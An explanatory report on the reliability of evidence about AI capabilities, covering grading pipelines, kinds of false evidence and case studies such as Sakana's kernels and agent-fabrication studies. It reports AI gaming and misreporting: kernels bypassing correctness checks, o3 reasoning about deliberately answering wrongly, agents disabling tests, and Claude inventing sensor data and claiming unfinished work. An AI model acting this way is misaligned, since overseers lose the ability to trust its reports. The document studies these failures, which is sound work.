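# Reliability of AI-generated reports and synthetic evidence in capability assessment

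## What counts as evidence of an AI system's capabilities, and how can it be false?

A capability assessment is a judgement of what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers assess a model before releasing it, governments check for dangerous abilities such as help with hacking or weapons, and businesses assess systems when choosing a product. Few of these people watch the system at work. They rely on scores from benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), evaluation reports that describe how a test went, logs of the system's actions, and research papers.

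AI systems produce a growing share of this evidence. Language models write test tasks, simulate users in conversations, grade answers, review logs that are too long for people to read, and draft papers. Any of this work can be wrong because of a mistake, a software bug or fabrication, and the error may make a system look more or less capable than it is. Following a single claim from its beginning is the easiest way to see where errors enter.

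### From task to decision

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 80.84% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The figure appeared in the model's system card, the report a developer publishes when it releases a model.

The claim starts with a set of 500 problems, which OpenAI, a competing developer, produced and human engineers checked were solvable. Someone who later reads only "80.84%" cannot judge how well the problems represent programming in general or whether the model was trained on them. For some other benchmarks, a language model generates the tasks. Caban (2026) points out in *Measurement Without Validity* that the generator's biases then enter the test before any answers are scored.

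The evaluator also needs a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and tools so that it can act as an agent, working through a task in many steps. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) stresses that the test measures the harness as well as the model. In figures reported by Anthropic, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with one harness and 64.7% with another. Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, short of time, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating Opus 4.6 itself and to analyse results. The company did not think this posed a significant risk for Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams under pressure may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

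The tested model generates the evidence during the run. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model writes out some reasoning and an action, such as a web search or a command, and the environment returns a result or an error message. That output feeds into the next step, and the loop continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit. A run can take a handful of steps or thousands. Its settings affect the score but are seldom reported. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 100,000 public results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed for a minimal rerun. Results for agent benchmarks never included the evaluation plan or the limits on the run.

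The run leaves a transcript, which *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a post on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute, describes as the log of an agent's activity on the task. Evaluations can now produce more text than people can practically read. *Transect* (2026), which presents a transcript-analysis tool from the same institute and Meridian Labs, reports one evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens (word fragments). Evaluators therefore use other models to read the transcripts. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, built a system in which language models score each transcript for signs of cheating against a written rubric. The evaluator then often works from a model's reading, and a different model or prompt can lead to a different conclusion from the same transcript.

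A grader converts the outcome into a score. The grader may be an answer key, a set of small programs that check whether the code works, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output). Most agent benchmarks record only pass or fail. Kirgis and colleagues note that this discards a lot of information: an agent might pass a bug-fix task because it understood the bug or because it copied a patch from the project's version history, and it might fail because it lacked skill or because the harness was defective. Anthropic averaged its SWE-bench figure over 25 trials, so one percentage summarizes thousands of attempts.

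Usually nobody repeats the measurement behind a reported result. Reuel and colleagues found that a single party had reported the result for 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs. A score's label can also be imprecise. They trace the claim that GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on "MATH" to accuracy on one subset of one version of that benchmark. If an AI agent wrote the report, readers lose another check. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond fabrication* that a human analyst can answer questions about a report. People often read an agent's report without seeing the code, the logs or the intermediate files.

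The last step is deciding which level of safeguards the model requires. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams summarised their findings in a Capabilities Report, a separate internal team criticised it, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive made the decision. Benchmarks did not settle whether the model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher, because its scores had roughly reached the level below which Anthropic could have ruled this out. The company relied mainly on staff impressions and on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do it. Outside readers receive the decision and a summary of the reasons.

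Losses along such a chain compound. In Caban's hypothetical example, task generation loses 30% of the valid signal, simulated users lose 20% and grading loses 25%, which leaves 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this rule as a heuristic, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. If one company's models do several of the jobs, they may share a bias, and the true figure could be lower.

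### Kinds of false evidence

Fabrication means reporting data, procedures or results other than those the researcher or agent used or obtained. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues), a method for checking AI-written papers against their code, separates these into data, experiment and result fabrication. In data fabrication, the paper names a real dataset but the code runs on made-up data. In experiment fabrication, the code follows a different procedure from the one reported. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, supposedly the share of attempts that reached the goal, but the script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. In result fabrication, the reported number contradicts the code's output. An agent can also invent work when writing the report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report that claimed a cross-check against a catalogue of 30 passages from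 one text and 14 from another, although the code contained no such catalogue.

Misattribution means reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run, for example an accuracy that an agent computed on one part of the data and reported for another. Alfaqeeh and colleagues separate it from fabrication because the two need different checks. Searching an agent's files for a reported number can expose a fabricated one, but a misattributed number will pass this check because it does appear in the files. Chen and colleagues, however, class a value that conflicts with the saved logs as result fabrication regardless of how it got into the paper, so their category can include numbers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues would call misattributed.

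Selective reporting means running many trials and presenting the best as if it were typical, as when an agent trains nearly the same model twenty times and reports only the top score. The best result can be reported accurately if it is labeled as the best. For example, Anthropic wanted a cautious upper estimate in its tests of Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, so it used the highest score that any training snapshot had reached and disclosed this.

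Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model reproduce memorised solutions. Most developers do not currently track or disclose contamination, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

Cheating means raising a test score by exploiting the test or breaking its rules instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might disable the checks that its program would otherwise fail. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI article by Hamin and Edelman, calls this grader gaming. It uses "solution contamination" for cases where a model finds information that reveals the solution, such as an online walkthrough. "Contamination" often refers to training data, but here the model gets the information during the run, so it is a form of cheating.

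Altered records are changed or replaced files that others would need to check a result. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of academic integrity for AI research systems, includes a typical case in which the agent saves a placeholder file under the name of a raw response from an AI service and presents the call to that service as genuine in its report. This is harder to deal with than a false statement in a report, because checkers rely on the files to detect false statements.

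These definitions describe a mismatch without specifying a motive. Chen and colleagues even count some ordinary coding bugs as experiment fabrication. The US Code of Federal Regulations is stricter. Its *Research misconduct* (2024) includes fabrication in misconduct but excludes honest error. Recklessness falls between the two. The current rule defines it as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, as Mondaq's *HHS ORI Final Rule on Research Misconduct* explains. A researcher who publishes a chatbot's text without carefully checking it could count as reckless, according to *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research*. It is much less clear what would count as intent in an AI agent.

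Careful reports also contain honest errors, such as misattributions. Anthropic removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication. The quotation had been credited to that model but came from Opus 4.6. The company also corrected the model name on several figures in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 two days after publication. It listed both corrections in a public changelog.

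Errors can overstate or understate a system's capabilities, and Kirgis and colleagues collected several that understated them. A scoring bug in HCAST, a task suite from the evaluation organisation METR, led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and an overly strict grading rule in the CORE-Bench benchmark led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Evaluators can also put too little effort into adapting the agent to the task, which Kirgis and colleagues call under-elicitation. More rarely, a model underperforms on purpose. In one test, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because performing too well would bring a penalty. Which kind of error matters more depends on the decision. A buyer loses money when capabilities are overstated, but understatement is the greater danger for a regulator who wants to know that a system cannot do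 something harmful.

### Two meanings of "synthetic"

People use "synthetic evidence" to mean two different things. In the legitimate sense, synthetic data is data generated by a model or program rather than collected from the world. *Synthetic Health Data* describes datasets that mirror the statistical properties of real measurements while containing few or none of them, which lets researchers work without exposing patients' records. Capability tests also use synthetic material openly, for instance when a language model plays a customer who wants to change a flight. The model may imitate real customers poorly, but nobody running the test presents its responses as theirs.

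In the other sense, the evidence is an invented result that its author presents as an observation. *Open Science at the generative AI turn* warns that people could share generated datasets without labelling them, or use them to falsely support a paper's claims. In one case from Chen and colleagues, a paper reported improvements of 15–30% over earlier methods on real datasets, but its code contained hard-coded scores beside a comment stating that it was creating synthetic data for demonstration. The code was harmless as a demonstration, but it became false evidence when the paper presented its output as a measurement.

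### What a doubtful report is worth

A simple example with invented numbers helps show how much a risk of false reporting weakens evidence. Suppose that a capable system passes a certain test with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.1. A pass is then nine times as likely from a capable system. This factor, called the likelihood ratio, multiplies the odds that the system is capable, so a pass moves someone who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%.

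Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the source is the kind that reports a pass whatever happened. A reported pass can come from such a source or from an honest one, so:

- if the system is capable, the probability of a reported pass is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92
- if it is incapable, the probability is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28

The ratio falls from 9 to 0.92/0.28, about 3.3, and the belief rises only to about 77%. The same arithmetic applies in reverse if the source might report a failure regardless. A reported failure then lowers the belief from 50% to about 23%, instead of to 10%.

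More passes from the same source help little. With *n* passes, the ratio is (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ). The numerator is at most 1 and the denominator is at least 0.2, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.2 = 5.

| Passes reported, none failed | Ratio, honest source | Ratio, doubtful source | Belief, doubtful source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 2 | 81 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 3 | 729 | 3.9 | 80% |
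| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 2.4 | 71% |

The ratio declines after the second pass. Even a capable system fails one test in ten, so a long run of passes begins to look like it came from a source that reports only passes.

A reported failure would show that the source isn't fabricating results in this crude way, but a cleverer source would invent a believable mixture of passes and failures. Let *c* be the probability that a capable system produces a given record and *i* the probability that an incapable one does. If the dishonest source imitates a capable system perfectly, the likelihood ratio is *c* / (0.2*c* + 0.8*i*). More results from the same source push this ratio towards 5 but never past it, because they cannot remove the doubt about whether the source is honest. Belief that the system is capable therefore levels off at 83%.

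A second source can raise the belief further if its faults are independent of the first one's. If it carries the same 20% risk and also reports a pass, the two likelihood ratios multiply to about 10.8 and the belief reaches 92%. The combined ratio cannot exceed 5 × 5 = 25. But independence is hard to achieve, because two laboratories that use the same contaminated benchmark or the same faulty LLM judge will tend to make the same errors. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this concern about a real assessment, where the evaluators came largely from the tested model's own family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions.

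The other way to raise the ceiling is to check the source by reading its transcripts or rerunning its code. If such checks cut the chance that the source always reports a pass from 20% to 2%, the ceiling rises from 5 to 50. A single reported pass then moves the belief to 88%, close to the 90% that an honest report would justify.

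## Have organisations been misled by false evidence about AI?

The 20% risk of a false report in the last example was invented, but the problem is real. The European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress both cited a study of AI whose data the author's university later disowned. Some claims that AI companies published about their systems, or heard from their own staff, also turned out to be overstated when someone checked them.

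### A study of AI in materials research

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a second-year doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper online called "Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation". He described an unnamed US company that had given an AI tool for discovering materials to the 1,018 scientists in its research laboratory. He reported that teams with the tool found 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product innovations than teams without it, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. The paper seemed to provide evidence of an effect that benchmarks can't measure.

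Prominent economists welcomed the paper. The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's analysis of the affair, quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu calling the work "fantastic" and his MIT colleague David Autor saying he was "floored". The Wall Street Journal, The Atlantic and Nature covered it. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists two official documents that referred to the paper: a Congressional Research Service report of 27 March 2025 and a European Central Bank publication of 1 April.

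MIT had already been reviewing the paper since early February, after Acemoglu and Autor took their doubts to the university. On 16 May, nearly six months after Toner-Rodgers posted the paper, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the preprint site arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and contacted the journal to which he had submitted it. Student privacy law and MIT policy kept the review confidential, so the officials who cited the paper in March and April had no public warning.

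Some warning signs were visible from the start. A student was the sole author of a study that needed years of cooperation from a very large company, the experiment had supposedly begun before he started his doctorate, and nearly every measure gave a clean, statistically significant result. These signs did not prove that the study was invented, but stronger evidence came in November 2025 from a Wall Street Journal investigation, Dugan and Lahart's *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*. According to Slashdot's summary, *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, the student told classmates that an agreement covering use of the data was fake. The manufacturers Corning and 3M said they had run no such experiment and had shared no data.

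MIT has not disclosed what its review found, and its statement does not say that anyone made up the data. An editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025) says that arXiv removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, and that Toner-Rodgers had not answered a request for comment. The reporting suggests that the data were invented, but no public finding has established this.

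The discredited paper provides no evidence either way about whether AI helps scientists. In the terms of the earlier example, its likelihood ratio is 1, so anyone who raised their estimate because of it should return to their original estimate, not a lower one.

### Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer"

On 20 February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that writes kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's calculations on a graphics processor. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. Few engineers write kernels well, so automating the work would be valuable. Sakana said its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

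*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which language models translate a PyTorch operation into a kernel. A harness runs the kernel, compares its output with PyTorch's and measures its speed. The models then receive the fastest kernels that passed and propose new versions, over many rounds. This search rewards any kernel that passes the comparison without doing the calculation, because skipping work makes it faster.

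Users of the social network X immediately began testing the published kernels. Within about a day, TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025) reported that one user had measured a threefold slowdown. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle error in Sakana's code and pointed out that two of the company's own benchmark runs gave conflicting results. Another user helped Sakana establish that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check through a memory flaw in the evaluation code. An update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) records that the company had publicly acknowledged this by 24 February.

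Sakana was therefore the first organisation to be misled. Its staff had checked the top kernels for accuracy on a range of inputs and for exploitative code, but missed the problem. Trade news sites had repeated the claim, though some readers learned of the claim and the correction together, for example from the newsletter *Import AI 401* (Clark, 2025), which reported both the speed-ups and the cheating. It is unclear whether anyone used the kernels because of the announcement.

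The size of the real gain took longer to work out. Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that early results put it "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. The company's original report had given a median speed-up of only 1.34× across all 250 tasks, which came from a benchmark called KernelBench. It also included one kernel that appeared to run 112 times faster than PyTorch.

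*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun et al., September 2025) reported results for a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws reduced the average speed-up from 3.13× to 1.49×. In some of the flawed tasks, for example, the correct output barely changes with the input, so a kernel can skip most of the calculation and still match it. Kernels that used such loopholes appeared to be 50 to 120 times faster. These flaws are in the benchmark and are separate from the memory flaw in Sakana's own code.

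It is still uncertain how many of the original results were false. Sakana first said that kernels had evaded the check "in a number of cases", then changed this to "a small percentage" in its revised report. Even a small percentage can badly distort an average. If 195 of 200 tasks had a true speed-up of 1.49× and the other five had a fake speed-up of 67×, the average would be 3.13×.

Researchers still use the roughly 30,000 kernels that Sakana released, but more carefully. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) uses them as a baseline for 59 problems. For each problem, a review step examines the fastest supposedly correct kernel. If that kernel games the test or merely calls PyTorch, the step rejects it and examines the next fastest.

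### Reflection 70B

An older case concerned whether a model's published scores were its own. On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a modified version of Meta's Llama 3.1. According to Davison in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, Shumer called it the world's top open-source model and said that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested". The press repeated the claim, including VentureBeat in *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model in the world*, and the cloud company Hyperbolic Labs worked late to host the model for its customers.

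Outside testers could not reproduce the scores. Shumer apologised after five days. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published a post-mortem about a month after the launch, along with the model, the data and the evaluation code. He blamed a bug in how the code handled responses from an outside service. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) gives the old and new scores. The score on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell from 79.7% to 70.8%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 99.2% to 95.2%. Two other scores fell by two or three points and two rose slightly.

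Not everyone accepted Chaudhary's explanation. Early users had suspected that the online version was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, because some answers seemed to refer to it. Chaudhary denied this and said he could reproduce some of the odd answers with the real model. One critic replied that a month was long enough to train a new model to give them. The original service ran on Glaive's own computers, so outsiders can't settle the question by testing the files Chaudhary released later.

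### Research claims about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published on 7 April 2026, describes staff giving the model too much credit for work it had really done. In the first weeks after Anthropic opened an early version to its employees on 24 February, several claims circulated that the model had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and concluded that the contributions were "real, but smaller or differently shaped than initially understood". In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In others, it was hard to say who had contributed what, even with the full timeline.

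These claims bore on a safety decision, because Anthropic had to judge whether the model could dramatically accelerate AI research, which it defines roughly as compressing two years of progress into one. Its combined index of benchmark results had been rising 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which earlier model it treated as the turning point. Anthropic attributed the faster rise to human research, based on interviews with the people involved, and cited the fact that the claims had shrunk as further evidence that AI was not the cause.

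Anthropic has not published the claims, their number or the details of the follow-up, so outsiders have little evidence to judge by. It also concedes a selection bias, since it examined only claims of large contributions. An important contribution that nobody had noticed would not have been investigated, so the process could lower the estimate of what the model had done but was unlikely to raise it.

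Readers can easily misread a productivity figure in the same part of the system card. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI help. The answers varied widely, and their geometric mean was about 4×. (The geometric mean of *n* answers is the *n*th root of their product, so answers of 2× and 8× give 4×.) But Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than 2×, partly because promising ideas still need large experiments, which depend on computing power. It thought doubling the pace of progress would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it observed, or roughly 40×.

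*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what "4×" means. On a strong reading, the AI tools help Anthropic as much as if every employee worked without them but did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. On a weaker reading, last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The weaker claim could be true while the benefit is much smaller, because people take on low-value tasks once AI makes them quick. The post's low-confidence guess is that the true figure in the strong sense is about 1.55×.

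The author also works out what a genuine 4× would imply. Let *L* be the factor by which staff speed up and *C* the factor by which computing power for experiments grows. The post assumes that research then speeds up by

*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

If *C* stays the same, quadrupling *L* makes research about 2.15 times as fast. The author attributes two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, so overall progress becomes about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the speed of overall progress would take an *L* of only about 5.3.

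Anthropic and Redwood therefore agree that a 4× gain would leave progress below the 2× threshold, but they disagree about how close it would come. If Anthropic is right, its staff's productivity would have to rise another tenfold to reach the threshold, whereas on Redwood's model it would have to rise by only another third. The result is sensitive to the exponent on *L*, which Redwood says could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. At 0.7, a true 4× gain would speed up progress by about 2.1× and cross the threshold, while at 0.3 it would give only about 1.3×. Redwood asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and its own view of the figure, and would prefer a third party to run such surveys.

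### How the cases differ

Only the MIT paper seems to involve an invented experiment, and a person wrote it. Sakana's experiments took place and the machine produced real timings, but the company had not adequately checked that the kernels performed the required computation. Anthropic's work was genuine, but people misinterpreted it. Reflection 70B is hard to classify. If Chaudhary is right, it was another case of unverified output, but if his critics are right, someone misrepresented which model was answering.

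The time to a correction seems to have depended on what other people could inspect.

| Case | What checkers could inspect | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|
| MIT paper | A paper about an unnamed company, with no public data | Almost 6 months |
| AI CUDA Engineer | Published kernels and code | About a day for the first refutations, 4 days for Sakana's admission |
| Reflection 70B | A model they could run | 5 days for an apology, about a month for new scores |
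| Mythos Preview claims | Internal records, open only to Anthropic | At most 6 weeks |

Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the first two differ in whether readers could rerun the work. Anonymous users with the right hardware overturned Sakana's main claim in a day. The MIT paper had far more distinguished readers, but they could not rerun any of it.

These cases don't give a rate of false evidence, because they leave out every case nobody detected. Adding others, such as Meta's leaderboard scores for Llama 4 or prosecutions over false claims about AI products, wouldn't fix this. Four known cases would imply about five in total if checkers catch 80% of false claims, but about 200 if they catch 2%. We can't tell from the cases which detection rate is closer to the truth, or how many honest reports appeared over the same period.

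The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. People tested Sakana's kernels because a hundredfold speed-up is so surprising, and a false claim of a 5% speed-up might have gone unnoticed. All four errors made AI look more capable than the evidence justified, but this may reflect what people choose to check more than which errors are common. Scoring faults that understate a model's ability, like those Kirgis and colleagues found, attract few sceptics. To estimate how common errors are, researchers have to choose a set of reports in advance and check all of them, including those that look fine.

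## How often do reports written by AI agents misstate the work behind them?

Several research teams have collected papers written by AI agents and checked every one for false reporting. In most of these collections, at least four papers in ten contained something that did not match the underlying work. The rate depends heavily on which system wrote the papers, what the checkers counted as false, and how much evidence they could see.

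### Checking papers against their code

The largest check used FabScore, the method from Chen and colleagues that separates data, experiment and result fabrication. A coding agent takes each paper and its code through four stages:

1. It lists the paper's claims. Each number in a results table or results section counts as one claim (for example, "baseline training time: 37.42 seconds"), and so does each figure.
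2. It reads the code and any saved logs, looking for a contradiction or for enough evidence to confirm the claim.
3. It runs the code for claims that reading alone could not settle.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

One verdict is "verified", three are the kinds of fabrication, and two, "no code files" and "insufficient evidence", mean that the claim cannot be verified. If a claim has several faults, the agent labels it by the earliest one, so a wrong dataset takes priority over a wrong procedure, and a wrong procedure over a wrong number.

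Chen and colleagues applied this to 144 papers with 6,978 claims. The agent verified 50.0% of the claims, could not verify 28.8% and judged 21.2% to be fabricated. Experiment fabrication was the most common kind, at 16.8% of all claims, followed by result fabrication at 3.0% and data fabrication at 1.4%.

The papers came from three fully automated research systems (Sakana AI's AI Scientist, MLR-Agent, and Analemma's FARS) and from Agents4Science, a conference where an AI had to be the main author but people could help.

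| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with any fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (2025) | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (2025) | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
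| FARS (2026) | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

The agent judged a much smaller share of claims to be fabricated in the accepted conference papers than in the rejected ones, but it was unable to check more than two-thirds of the claims in the accepted papers. Among the claims it could settle, it judged 37% to be fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. Leaving out the claims it couldn't settle raises the overall rate from 21% to 30%.

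*Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 collections of code and results from AutoSOTA, another automated research system, and found that 92 did not include enough evidence to be checked reliably. In 79 of these, a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

The last column of the table also depends on how many claims a paper makes. The accepted papers made about 90 claims each and the MLR-Agent papers about 18. If every claim independently had a 1% chance of being false, about 60% of 90-claim papers would contain a false claim, compared with about 17% of 18-claim papers. A mostly accurate paper can therefore be more likely to count as fabricated than one with the same error rate, simply because it makes more claims.

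### What FabScore counts as fabrication

Most people would describe some of the causes as making things up. In 64.6% of the data fabrications, the code used mock data instead of the real data described in the paper. In 44.6% of the experiment fabrications, a simulated or hard-coded value replaced part of the experiment. Other causes could easily be mistakes, such as a wrong formula or metric (24.0% of the experiment fabrications) or steps that differ from the paper's description (18.8%). In 85.9% of the result fabrications, the reported number conflicts with the system's own saved files. For example, one FARS paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points, but the results file recorded 2.2.

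Mock data and invented values make up about 40% of the fabricated claims, or 8% of all claims. The 8% figure is a better estimate than 21% of how often agents invent evidence, but it is still rough because a Claude model sorted the claims by cause and the human reviewers checked only the verdicts.

Six AI researchers reviewed the claims that the method flagged as fabricated in 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 claims flagged when the coding agent Claude Code did the checking, a precision of 98.6%, and 270 of the 337 flagged when OpenAI's Codex did, or 80.1%. Codex's most common error was to allege fabrication where the reviewers saw too little evidence to decide. Chen and colleagues therefore chose Claude Code to check the full set of papers.

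High precision means few false alarms, but it doesn't measure how many fabrications the method misses. The reviewers did not search the papers for missed fabrications because that would have taken too much work. Codex's results suggest that Claude Code missed many. If both agents divided the papers into the same claims, Claude Code failed to flag at least 128 of the 270 fabrications that people confirmed for Codex. The method also misses false statements without a number, because its first stage doesn't extract them. The 21.2% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least under FabScore's broad definition.

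### Results from other studies

The widely repeated figure that agents fabricate results 80% of the time comes from *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author as FabScore. *MLR-Bench* collected 201 research tasks from machine-learning workshops but tested the experimental stage on only ten. In eight of those, Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported results that came from synthetic or placeholder data. Eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate of about 44% to 97%, and the figure describes one agent that is now well out of date.

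*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) tested newer agents on harder work. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Nine agents each attempted all 15, submitting a paper, code and logs for each, for a total of 135 submissions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then judged each submission against integrity requirements that the agents had seen in advance, such as making every number traceable to a log entry.

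Only 21 of the 135 submissions met all the integrity requirements. Of the 114 that failed, 90 had a paper that did not match its code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. Many had several of these faults. Only two presented hard-coded values as computed results, which fits the finding by Alfaqeeh and colleagues that most unsupported numbers in a sample of these papers were misattributed.

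A submission failed if it missed a single requirement. If meeting 90% of the requirements had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed, still fewer than a quarter. The choice of judge mattered more. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents under test, and it came first. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a judge from another company, twice as many passed, but the agents, grouped by company, ranked in the same order. This ranking is therefore better supported than the overall failure rate of 84%.

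Those tasks were difficult, but the agents could attempt them honestly. *SciIntegrity-Bench* used 33 scenarios in which an honest agent had to admit that it could not complete the task. In one, the sensor data file contained nine column headings but no readings. Anthropic's Claude reported that it had loaded 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C, named four machines that weren't in the file and issued a maintenance schedule for them.

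Human annotators examined 231 runs, one for each of seven models in each scenario, and found explicit misconduct in 36 (15.6%). The study's headline figure of 34.2% also includes runs with flawed methods but no misconduct. Both averages depend on the mix of scenarios. When data were missing, 81% of runs had a problem of some kind, but no model peeked at test data or hid unfavourable metrics in the scenarios that gave it the opportunity. The study measured how agents behave in situations that invite these problems, but it did not measure how often such situations arise in real research.

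Agents can also introduce errors when they only write up completed work. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a summary of each of 51 published papers, along with its tables, figures, references and any available code. The agents wrote the full papers, which the researchers compared with the originals. Claude Code's papers contained more than ten serious contradictions on average, such as wrong numbers or incorrect descriptions of a method, and Codex's contained about three. Claude Code's papers nevertheless scored higher for presentation.

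In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied how agents reach their conclusions by running three models more than 25,000 times on tasks such as identifying an unknown chemical or simulating a material, across eight scientific domains. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of the reasoning records as hypotheses, tests, evidence and so on. In 68% of these records, the agent at least once obtained a result and did not use it. In only 26% did the agent revise a hypothesis because a test had contradicted it.

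Human experts agreed with the labels about 96% of the time on 25 records, so the labelling seems sound. But ignoring evidence is different from reporting it falsely. Agents ignored evidence most often, at a rate of 82%, in tasks that mainly required following a known procedure, which were also the tasks they did best on. An agent following a reliable procedure may not need every intermediate reading. The 68% rate is a reason to distrust an agent's conclusions on open questions, but we can't treat it as an estimate of how many reports are false. The models were also old by the time the study appeared, with the newest dating from September 2025.

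### Why the percentages can't be compared

| Study | What counts as one case | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, FabScore | A number or figure in a paper | 6,978 | 21.2% fabricated |
| The same study | A paper with code | 144 | 48% with at least one fabrication |
| Chen and colleagues, MLR-Bench | A research task | 10 | 8 with synthetic or placeholder results |
| Lee and colleagues | A paper with code and logs | 135 | 114 failed at least one integrity requirement |
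| *SciIntegrity-Bench* | A run on an impossible task | 231 | 36 with explicit misconduct |
| Miyai and colleagues | A write-up of finished research | 51 papers per agent | About 3 or more than 10 serious errors each |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | A record of an agent's reasoning | A sample from over 25,000 runs | 68% ignored some evidence |

The failure rate depends heavily on whether one counts requirements or whole papers. In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the individual integrity requirements, but 4 of its 15 papers failed. Its failure rate was therefore about 2% by requirement and 27% by paper.

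The studies also used tasks chosen for different purposes. Lee and colleagues chose problems to challenge the best agents, and *SciIntegrity-Bench* was designed around problems with no honest solution. Neither set represents ordinary use. FabScore's papers are closer to what people publish, but Chen and colleagues could include only papers with code, and they sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected conference papers. Their figure of 70% for the conference papers as a whole depends on that equal split.

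### Why agents misstate their work

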